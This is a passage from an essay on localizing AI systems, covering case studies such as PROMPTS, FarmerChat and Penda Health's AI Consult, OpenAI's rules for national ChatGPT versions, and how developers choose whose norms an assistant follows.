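The automated part handles about 80% of nearly 12,000 questions a day, which leaves roughly 2,400 for the staff. Jacaranda also signed agreements with county governments before each launch and sends the messages under the county's name, so mothers see them as coming from a public service they trust.

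Jacaranda trained its own language model because the available ones barely supported some of its languages. One developer argued that waiting a year for better GPT models would have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. Commercial models later outperformed Jacaranda's Swahili model. The training was useful until then, but the parts of PROMPTS that have kept their value are those a better general model doesn't replace, such as the help desk and the agreements with the counties.

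Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, tested PROMPTS in a randomized trial with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities, half of which invited women to join. Women at those facilities did slightly better, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, on five of six summary measures, including knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care. For example, 48% made the recommended number of postnatal visits, compared with 41% at the other facilities, though this difference is clear only after adjusting for the characteristics of the women and facilities. The trial found no clear effect on the sixth measure, seeking care for danger signs, although encouraging this is one of the main purposes of PROMPTS. The women reported all outcomes themselves, and the trial was too small to detect effects on health. PROMPTS costs 74 cents per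 woman, so even small gains may be worth the money.

In promotional material, AI4D, a program that supports AI for development, credits PROMPTS with a 20% increase in attendance at prenatal checkups. But in the trial, women at the inviting facilities averaged 4.73 checkups and the others averaged 4.65, a difference of less than 2% that may be due to chance.

The trial also ended in August 2022, before Jacaranda added the language model, so the measured gains come from reminders, prewritten advice and the help desk. The news site Context reported that PROMPTS still sent prewritten automatic replies shortly before the change, and that Jacaranda was initially aiming for about 85% accuracy.

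### FarmerChat: spoken questions from the field

FarmerChat answers questions about crops for about 15,000 farmers in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Many of them would rather speak than type, and they often ask while working in the field. FarmerChat gets part of its knowledge from transcripts of videos made by farmers, which its parent organization has been sharing since 2008. Developers machine-translated the transcripts into English, the language the system searches in, and people then checked the translations.

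Farming advice has to follow the rules of the local agriculture department. The government of Andhra Pradesh promotes natural farming and opposes chemicals, so for farmers there FarmerChat searches only the state's documents, not the general collection. A model that knows the region's crops very well could still recommend a pesticide that the state doesn't want farmers to use.

Speech recognition caused some of the worst errors. One system confused "mushroom" with *masoor*, the Hindi for red lentils, after which even perfect farming advice would have been about the wrong crop. The usual measure for such systems is

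word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken.

If the system gets one word wrong in a farmer's ten-word question, the word error rate is 10%, whether the word is "please" or the name of the crop. The FarmerChat team therefore added a score that penalizes errors in crop names, pests, diseases, units and numbers, which make up about a fifth of the vocabulary farmers use. The team also wrote correct transcripts of recordings from its own users and tests every new speech model against them. Before farmers see FarmerChat's answers, a second language model checks them against guidelines.

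FarmerChat could not fully support some of the languages its farmers speak. Most models don't support Oromo, which is spoken in one of the project's two Ethiopian zones. For Kikuyu, in Kenya, models could write text but no speech recognition existed. In Bihar, where farmers mix Bhojpuri with Hindi, the team wrote a glossary that converts common Bhojpuri words into Hindi before the question reaches the model. An expert on the project said that words known only within a small area are "almost impossible" for an application of this size to handle. FarmerChat has a single use, but it serves farmers in four countries, so it has some of the problems of a general assistant.

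Recruiting users was difficult too. Visiting farmers in person cost too much, so FarmerChat advertised on Facebook, where many people assumed a free service must be a scam. Dennison and colleagues describe how the team built the system but not whether farmers' harvests or incomes improved, so the figure of 15,000 users measures only how many people the system reached.

### Changing the model or changing what surrounds it

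Dennison and colleagues distinguish two ways to adapt a system. Developers can train the model further, which changes its weights. Or they can leave the weights alone and change the instructions, the documents it consults and the steps before and after it answers. (Steering vectors fit neither group neatly, since they alter the model's calculations but not its weights.)

Most teams started with instructions, which take little effort and are easy to undo. They also relied on retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of approved documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. Retrieval works well for facts that change. When Rajasthan introduced payments for families with a newborn girl, ASHABot could not answer questions about them until experts noticed the gap in its logs and added the policy to the collection, which required no retraining.

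Teams trained a model when the existing one lacked an ability rather than a fact. Prompting cannot make a speech recognizer built for adults recognize a seven-year-old's speech, so ReadAI's developers trained their own on about 2,500 hours of recordings from 180,000 children. Jacaranda trained its model for similar reasons.

There are cheaper forms of training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a model's original table of weights W and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

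W′ = W + s·BA,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, developers have to train only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. FarmerChat's developers tried LoRA and kept much of the improvement from full training at a lower cost, but it slowed the replies so much that they didn't deploy it.

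Retrieval can also be slow. ASHABot translates a question, searches its documents and translates the answer back, so its developers ask health workers to wait at least 30 seconds between messages. PROMPTS avoids these steps because its trained model replies directly. The choice between retrieval and training depends on both what the model lacks and how quickly users need an answer.

Keeping local knowledge in documents rather than in a model's weights also lets a team switch to a better model as soon as one appears, without training again. Because general models have been improving so fast, this is a strong reason to train only when nothing else works.

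### Labor, upkeep and the next site

The projects needed people's time more than anything else. A FarmerChat developer estimated that 80% of the work of training a model goes into collecting and preparing data. ReadAI needed 2,900 volunteers, in addition to its trained annotators, to label 33,000 recordings. They spent 475 hours, or about 52 seconds per recording.

Shiksha Copilot shows how such work accumulates. Teachers have to review roughly 800 lesson plans for each of six grades in every state:

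800 × 6 = 4,800 plans per state.

At an assumed ten minutes per plan, teachers would need 800 hours to review the plans for one state and 4,000 hours for five. They have to repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes, and an expert on the project feared that the project could not sustain this. The diabetes clinic's review would take 25 hours, but it would cover only a sample of answers, whereas teachers check every plan before it reaches a classroom.

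Language models can take over some of this work. *Digital Harf*, the Arabic speech therapy system, generates its own pictures and exercises according to clinical and cultural criteria. Thirteen speech therapists reviewed the unfiltered material and accepted 90.1% of it. A therapist would still have to check every item to find the roughly one in ten that are unsuitable. A trial now under way is testing whether the exercises improve children's speech.

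Some of the work never ends, because the system depends on people to answer what it can't. In CataractBot, which answers questions from eye-surgery patients, doctors review every reply. This works because they were already answering patients on WhatsApp. ASHABot forwarded hard questions to local experts, but they had other duties and often replied after the health worker had left the patient. VetBot relied on volunteers, without government or other institutional support, and struggled to grow.

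These cases qualify the claim that localization is tractable. All eight teams could say what their system was for and whom it served, and most could tell when it failed. The teams differed in whether someone had time to fix it. A clinic with a willing nurse can probably maintain a localized chatbot, but one whose nurses are overworked may be better off with a plain leaflet.

A second site can reuse the software, but it needs local documents, formats, glossaries and human reviewers, and these take the most labor. In Colombia, work on ReadAI has centered on adapting the Indian system.

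### Measured benefits at Penda Health

The best evidence that a system like this improves care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. As an officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice. The tool uses GPT-4o without further training, with a prompt that contains Kenyan treatment guidelines, details about Penda and examples of what should trigger each color.

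Much of the adaptation concerned working habits. Early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that Penda's officers don't usually fill, and suggested tests that the clinics couldn't do. Alerts also came too late if the officer had already explained the treatment to the patient, so the developers made the tool check each part of the notes as soon as the officer finished it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors, who did not know which officers had it, graded a sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling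 better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients, a difference that may be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Some of the gain may come from management, and the study can't separate its effect from the software's. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts ran invisibly in the background. The effect grew after Penda appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individual officers and told them how they compared with their peers.

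Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics, without incentives to use the tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as patients who returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, so a modest benefit remains possible.

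Expert reviewers judged that notes and treatment plans did improve. They also rated about 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The model cost 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to localization. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A heart murmur sounds the same in Nairobi as in London, so general medical knowledge probably contributed more to that success than anything in the prompt about Kenya. Localization matters more for advice on which tests to order, because that advice is useless if the clinic can't do them.

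From 2019, Penda's earlier software used fixed decision trees, with no language model, to remind officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to those guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although other efforts to improve quality were going on at the same time. Local rules may therefore achieve a great deal without AI in the few areas they cover, while the language model adds coverage of everything else.

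### Comparisons with an unadapted model

Both Penda studies compared AI Consult with no AI, and the PROMPTS trial compared PROMPTS with ordinary care. None of them shows what a general model would have achieved without the local work. The Japanese email experiment did make that comparison, but only for five short texts.

*Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) compares adapted and unadapted versions of the same model. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B for the nonprofit HelpMum, once on maternal health and once on vaccination, with material meant for Nigerian mothers. Two Nigerian doctors then rated answers to 100 questions on each subject without knowing which model had written each answer.

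| | Maternal health, original | Maternal health, adapted | Vaccination, original | Vaccination, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Suitability for African settings (out of 5) | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Advice unsuited to the setting | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

Training made the vaccination model worse in every respect, including its fit with African settings, which the training was meant to improve. Most of the new safety concerns involved keeping vaccines cold, which is a serious issue where the power often fails. Chance could easily explain the fall from 14 to 7 problems in maternal health, but it is a much less likely explanation for the rise from 13 to 38 in vaccination.

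The most likely cause is the training data. A doctor wrote about 32% of the maternal material, whereas GPT-4o generated about 89% of the vaccination material from web pages and no clinician contributed any. The maternal set was also four times as large, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered more. If data quality was the cause, successful localization depends on the labor that makes it expensive.

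The study has other limits. Both doctors work for HelpMum, language models wrote the test questions, and no mother read the answers. The training covered both medicine and Nigeria, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of localization. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small, old model, and a current one might need less medical training.

Penda could easily run a better comparison because AI Consult can already work in the background without showing its alerts. Two versions could process the same notes, one with the full prompt and one without the Kenyan guidelines and details about Penda. Kenyan doctors could then grade both sets of alerts without knowing which was which. No patient's care would change, and the difference between the grades would measure what the local information adds to the advice. Measuring its effect on patients would require a trial like the one suggested for the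 diabetes clinic.

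## Who is chosen as the audience, and who chooses

Jacaranda Health decided that PROMPTS would serve pregnant women and new mothers, and FarmerChat's team decided which languages to support. Zhou and colleagues consider it an advantage of localization that developers have to make such choices openly. But the people a system leaves out seldom had a say in the choice, and their chances of changing it depend largely on who made it.

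### Companies, governments, charities and communities

| Who chooses | Reasons to include a group | Reasons to leave it out | What people left out can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | It will pay, or its government will | It is small or poor, or serving it carries legal risk | Buy from a competitor, if there is one |
| Government | It has a duty to citizens, or wants a local industry | The group is foreign, critical or speaks an unofficial language | Vote or go to court, in some countries |
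| Charity | Its need is great and donors care about it | No donor will pay, or results are hard to show | Complain, with little leverage |
| Community | They are its own members | They are outsiders or dissenters, or money is short | Argue with people they know |

The cost of adapting a system rises little with the number of people who will use it, so companies favor large groups. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that the Hong Kong firm Votee AI trained a model for Cantonese, which has about 80 million speakers, for around $250,000. Suppose that 2% of a language's speakers become customers and each brings in a dollar of profit a year. A Cantonese model would earn $1.6 million a year and repay its cost in about two months. A model that cost the same for a language with 50,000 speakers would earn $1,000 a year and take 250 years to repay its cost.

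Profit per customer matters too, so a small rich group may get its own version before a large poor group does. General models also tend to favor populous countries, so the people the market neglects are often those who most need an adapted system.

A government can fund language technology for groups that no company would serve, but it may want a national model for other reasons. According to Gordon, European governments mainly want to keep personal data at home, those in the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier will cut off their access. A model could meet all these aims and still work only in the official language.

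Charities can choose their audience by need, as Jacaranda did, but they depend on donors and permission from the authorities. A community knows its own needs best. The Berlin tenants' association can ask its members what they want, though a subtenant without a written lease may not be a member. *Plurification in/of language technology* (Koch and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a project in which speakers of African languages helped build translation systems and supplied knowledge of spelling and dialect. The paper adds that the project's data are open to everyone, including people who want to exploit them. A community that chooses its own audience can therefore still lose control of what others do with its language.

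### OpenAI's rules for national versions

Several parties often choose the audience together. When OpenAI (2025) launched its national partnership program, OpenAI for Countries, it offered governments a customized ChatGPT for their citizens and help building data centers. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. OpenAI also promised to coordinate with the US government, whose export controls give it a say in where the technology goes, as Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* points out. A company and two governments therefore take part in the choice, while the people who will use the system do so only through their government, if at all.

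According to Axios, how far OpenAI would customize ChatGPT was a major open question. OpenAI partly answered it in a policy published on February 6, 2026.

| Commitment | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| No help with severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance | All uses of its models |
| No large-scale exclusion or manipulation, and no erosion of civic participation | All uses of its models |
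| Easy access to reliable safety-critical information | OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT |
| Localization may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts | OpenAI's own consumer products |
| Each answer states what type of content the law has required OpenAI to omit, and why | OpenAI's own consumer products |

The pilot for Estonian students is an easy case, because few people would object to an assistant that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. Even so, a curriculum affects the substance of answers as well as their tone. If an Estonian and a Spanish student each ask for the main events of 1940, a version built for Estonian schools might begin with the Soviet annexation of Estonia, which a version for Spanish schools might leave out. Both lists could be accurate.

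Taken literally, the rule would forbid this, as well as giving one user 112 and another 911 as the emergency number. A more workable reading is that the same specific question must get the same facts everywhere. If either student asks what happened to Estonia in 1940, the two versions should agree. An outside evaluator could check this by asking both versions several hundred such questions and comparing the facts in the answers. Developers could still decide what comes first in the answer to a broad question, which can considerably influence a student's view of history.

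OpenAI says that it will name the type of missing information in the answer itself, without revealing the content, and that it will mark any information it adds. A user who sees such a notice can look elsewhere, but the omission still changes the balance of facts, so allowing disclosed omissions is in effect an exception to the rule about substance. Disclosure is also of little use against a change in emphasis. If further training makes a model describe a government more warmly, nothing is missing that could be reported. Only the rule about balance covers that case, and users would have trouble noticing a breach.

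### A version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by the UAE president's brother. The chatbot would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that they were designing it for the government's use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

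That last claim comes from a single unnamed source and describes what the UAE wanted, which OpenAI may not have agreed to. If the report is right, it matters which uses each of OpenAI's commitments covers. A consumer version of ChatGPT that favored the monarchy's position would break the rule about the balance of facts. A version for civil servants may not count as a consumer product. In that case, only the commitments covering all uses would apply, and a model could probably repeat an official line on foreign policy without breaking them.

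Residents would keep the global version, with notices where Emirati law prohibits an answer. OpenAI has reason to please the UAE because MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, owns part of OpenAI, and Albergotti notes that the country may matter again as OpenAI tries to raise another $50 billion. OpenAI also has reason to be careful, since Albergotti thinks the immediate risk in censoring answers is bad press.

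Abu Dhabi and OpenAI have since become closer. On November 2, 2026, the emirate's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the two sides signed several agreements, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) lists four, on government services, energy, investment and education. It also describes a pilot, part of a wider government initiative, in which AI helps check food import applications and officials make the final decision. A senior official said the partnership began early in the year, according to Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026). The agreements don't show whether OpenAI finished the version that Albergotti described.

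*Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi also has its own model, Jais 3, from a local university and the company Inception42. The Jais platform can transcribe standard Arabic and dialects from 19 Arab countries, so its potential audience is far larger than the UAE. But most people who live in the UAE are foreign nationals, and many of them speak Hindi, Malayalam, Urdu or Tagalog at home. A Filipino cleaner who wants to know whether an employer may keep her passport needs Emirati law explained in a language she reads well. An assistant in Emirati Arabic would not help her, and she has no vote she could use to ask for a better one.

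### Latam-GPT and regional choice

*La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) describes Latam-GPT as a system made by and for Latin America. Because it is open source, a hospital in Bolivia or a town council in Honduras can decide whom to adapt it for, without permission from OpenAI or its own government. This matters for small countries, which a company would probably serve last.

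The phrase "by and for Latin America" does not specify which Latin Americans. A Quechua speaker in Peru benefits only if someone includes Quechua. Spanish and Portuguese are colonial languages in the region. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that speech systems can extend colonial rule into digital infrastructure when they favor such languages over Indigenous ones. A regional model can therefore reduce dependence on the United States while repeating a similar hierarchy within the region.

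A model built by local developers may not fit local users well either. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) concludes that even regional models lack cultural alignment, although the makers of some, including Jais, promote them as culturally aware. The strongest argument for Latam-GPT is that many different groups can adapt it, so the original model doesn't have to suit all of them.

### People whom a locale misses

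In Estonia, an assistant based on the curriculum could serve most students well and still disadvantage those who speak Russian at home. Migrants in the UAE face a similar problem on a larger scale. Other people differ from the typical user in less obvious ways, such as age.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, measured the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a country and 0.354 between countries. A system designed for the average Japanese person could therefore fit some Japanese users almost as poorly as one designed for a neighboring country. Some of the difference within countries may be noise, because averages for small groups are less stable. But single demographic groups differed from the full national sample more than random subsets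 of it did, so it isn't all noise.

Participants gave both their own views and the views they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. A ministry that asks experts what the nation values will mostly collect perceived expectations. So will a company that asks a language model to simulate local people, because the simulated answers were closer to perceived expectations than to personal views in nearly all the cultures studied. The simulations also matched people under 45 better than older people, and Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian residents better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

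Choosing topics is also part of choosing an audience. When participants picked questions that revealed something about their culture, Singaporeans chose religion and politics each about two percentage points more often than the four-country average. A developer who used the Chinese participants' list of topics in Singapore would give religion too little attention.

When nobody adapts a system for a group, the group's members have to adapt it themselves. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The workers rewrote drafts in their own voice, added local sources and tried one tool after another, and sometimes gave up when fixing a draft took more effort than it was worth. The interviews date from 2023, and drafts from newer tools probably need less fixing. *Alignment Debt* (2025) argues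 more generally that such work falls on users when designers treat Western users as the default and everyone else as an edge case.

### What users say they want

Some people would rather not have a system adapt to them. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages about possible tools for their dialect.

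| Tool | Share who would find it useful |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands the dialect | 71% |
| Dictation from spoken dialect into Standard German | 61% |
| Dictation from spoken dialect into written dialect | 58% |
| Chatbot that understands the dialect | 52% |
| Voice assistant that answers in the dialect | 48% |
| Chatbot that answers in the dialect | 34% |
| Spelling or grammar checker for the dialect | 25% |

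Respondents were keener on software that understands their dialect than on software that answers in it, but nearly half would welcome a voice assistant that did both. Dictation into dialect was fairly popular, perhaps because the words are still the speaker's own. Most respondents (59%) opposed spelling checkers, several of them because they wanted their writing to reflect exactly how people speak where they live and did not want software to impose a standard version.

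The averages combine groups with different preferences. Low German speakers favored spelling checkers more than other speakers in Germany and Austria did, and 87% of the Swiss respondents wanted a voice assistant that understands dialect. The researchers recruited people partly through dialect societies, and about a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Excluding those active respondents hardly changed the ranking.

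These results may not apply to the diabetes clinic's Sylheti speakers, who may not read standard Bengali well. Most German dialect speakers also know Standard German, so an assistant that answers in it still serves them.

Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, asked 491 people in the United States whether the short replies suggested by messaging software should adapt to five features of the incoming message: names, words for parents, countries, African American English and an informal online style. More people favored adapting to style than to names. For African American English, similar shares answered "never" and "always". The 14 participants who spoke it were 21.6% more likely than the others to want at least some adaptation, but 14 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

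Participants who favored adaptation mentioned social norms, cultural differences and the wish to match the other person's way of speaking. Those against it worried about stereotypes and false assumptions, or doubted that software could do it well. One participant pointed out that a name of foreign origin doesn't mean its bearer grew up with that background. Participants' behavior also differed from their stated views. When they wrote their own replies to messages in African American English, almost none used its features.

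In a more recent survey, *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), readers slightly preferred story morals written by people from their own region and language group. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) asked people in nine countries open questions about which parts of their culture matter to them. Together, the surveys give developers good reason to offer adaptation as a setting that each user can turn off, though a preference for local morals doesn't show that people want a national assistant.

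### An unmarried user asks about contraception

A setting cannot resolve every disagreement. Suppose a 24-year-old unmarried woman lives in a country where contraception is legal but most people disapprove of sex before marriage. She asks a health assistant which methods she can get and how reliable they are. The assistant could answer as it would for a married woman, add a reminder of what her community expects, or decline to answer.

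There are serious reasons to defer to the local norm. People who live together have some claim to set their own standards, and outsiders have often presented their own sexual norms as universal. A service that offends families or officials may also have to close. PROMPTS, for example, depends on agreements with county governments. The woman herself may also share the norm and want an answer that respects it.

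These are good reasons to word the answer carefully, but weaker reasons to withhold it. The norm describes the whole population, whereas the assistant answers people who ask about contraception. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 unmarried women, 700 disapprove of sex before marriage and 300 do not. If 5% of the first group and 40% of the second ask the question, the assistant hears from 35 women who disapprove and 120 who don't. About 77% of the women who ask don't share the norm, even though 70% of the whole group does.

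A country's norms may also be less settled than they look from outside. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in five countries to judge situations in which a personal preference conflicts with a local norm, such as how to enter a host's sauna in Finland. Participants agreed with one another least about situations in their own country. Many of the situations concern etiquette, so disagreement about contraception could be larger or smaller.

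In the same study, the models insisted on the norm more often in scenarios set in Asia or the Middle East than in Western or Latin American ones. They also allowed people less freedom in their own country than they allowed foreign visitors. If health assistants behave similarly, a foreign tourist would get a franker answer about contraception than a local woman would.

A second position is that all localization should stay within common limits. How well a contraceptive method works, what its side effects are and when to seek urgent care don't depend on local opinion, and a mistake could leave the woman with an unwanted pregnancy or a serious illness. Fixed limits protect people who would be outvoted, and evaluators can test them. But somebody has to set these limits. OpenAI set one by promising access to safety-critical information, although nobody in the woman's country elected OpenAI. Human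 rights treaties have a better claim to legitimacy because governments negotiated them, but governments disagree about what the treaties require on contraception.

The third position leaves the decision to the individual user. She asked the question, almost certainly has better information about the norm than the model has, and will face most of the consequences. If she wants to discuss her faith or her family, she can say so. But she can only choose between options she has heard of, so this position depends on common standards for the facts. It is also less convincing if the user is 13 and an adult may be abusing her.

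The best answer probably combines the second and third positions. Every adult should get the same medical facts, and the user should decide how much to hear about values. The assistant still needs local knowledge to be useful, such as which clinics serve unmarried women without asking questions. It might also warn the user that relatives could read the conversation on a shared phone. This kind of localization helps an unmarried woman act against the local norm, so adapting to a place does not have to mean enforcing the majority's views.

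The problem would be harder if the law forbade giving her this information. OpenAI could comply and tell her that it had left something out. That would satisfy its promise of disclosure but perhaps not its promise of safety-critical information, and the February policy doesn't rank the two. She would at least know to look elsewhere, which is better than getting a misleading answer but may help little if she has nowhere else to look.

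### One culture as the default

A deeper objection is that localization leaves one culture at the center and treats the others as adjustments to it. For example, the Mexican version of an American program is defined by its changes to the original, and Mexicans had no part in deciding what the program is for.

Koch and Giunchiglia provide the theory behind this objection. They criticize work that deals with culture only in a system's output, for example by rewriting an answer more politely, and they argue that adding examples of "other cultures" cannot be enough. They say culture enters at five levels: the technical core, the data, the surrounding norms and laws, the economics of who does the work and who profits, and the setting where people use the system. By this standard, giving a chatbot a Bengali prompt changes very little, because an American company would still own the model and people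 elsewhere would still have decided what it learned.

They want systems that support several locally grounded ways of knowing. One of their examples is Giunchiglia's Universal Knowledge Core, which links words in many languages to a shared set of concepts, so it can connect two languages without going through English. FarmerChat, by contrast, translates farmers' videos into English before searching them. If English has no exact word for a local soil type or a stage in a crop's growth, the translation may lose a distinction that matters to the farmer. A shared set of concepts could preserve that distinction if someone had recorded it.

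*Semiotic internationalization and localization of computer programs* (2018) describes a related difficulty for designers, who have to guess from within one culture which parts of a program will matter in another. It also considers the opposite view, that people should adapt to technology, and asks why anyone who holds it would localize at all.

One reply is that refusing to localize would leave the default in place. If the diabetes clinic rejected a Bengali prompt as too shallow, its patients would get the unadapted model. A second reply is that the objection applies more to localization by outsiders than to localization in general. The Berlin tenants' association decides what its assistant is for, whose questions it answers and when it refers someone to a lawyer. Its members control more than the wording, even though they didn't build the model. The Universal Knowledge Core also requires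 such decisions, since someone has to judge when words in two languages express the same concept.

These replies don't answer the economic part of the objection. The association depends on a supplier that can raise its prices or withdraw the model, and some of the value of its members' questions may go to that supplier. Building a separate model would reduce this dependence, but few communities can afford one that works as well. For now, a community can more realistically insist on owning its documents and test questions, and on being able to move them to another model. This is a partial remedy, as Koch and Giunchiglia would probably say.

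### Whether general competence avoids the choice

Developers of a general assistant choose its audience through the training data and the default answers, even though anyone can write to it. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a survey of cultural values, and most models' answers leaned toward the United States when the prompt named no culture. The developers never had to announce this audience, and they may not have chosen it deliberately.

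General models also differ in how they treat a conflict between a norm and a preference. In Borah and colleagues' tests, a small Mistral model almost always followed the norm, whereas a Llama model and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference much more often. Further training to follow instructions had pushed the Mistral model toward norms and the Llama model toward preferences. A clinic that picks one of these models for its price is therefore also choosing how the model is likely to treat the unmarried woman's question, which the clinic can't learn from the price list.

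A more competent assistant would reduce the problem. It could ask the woman where she lived and whether she wanted any discussion of values. It would also serve migrants and minorities whom no national version was designed for. But once it knew that she lived in a country that restricts information about contraception, it would still have to answer, refuse, or refuse and explain why. Its developers would have to decide which, and for a general assistant they would have to do so for every country.
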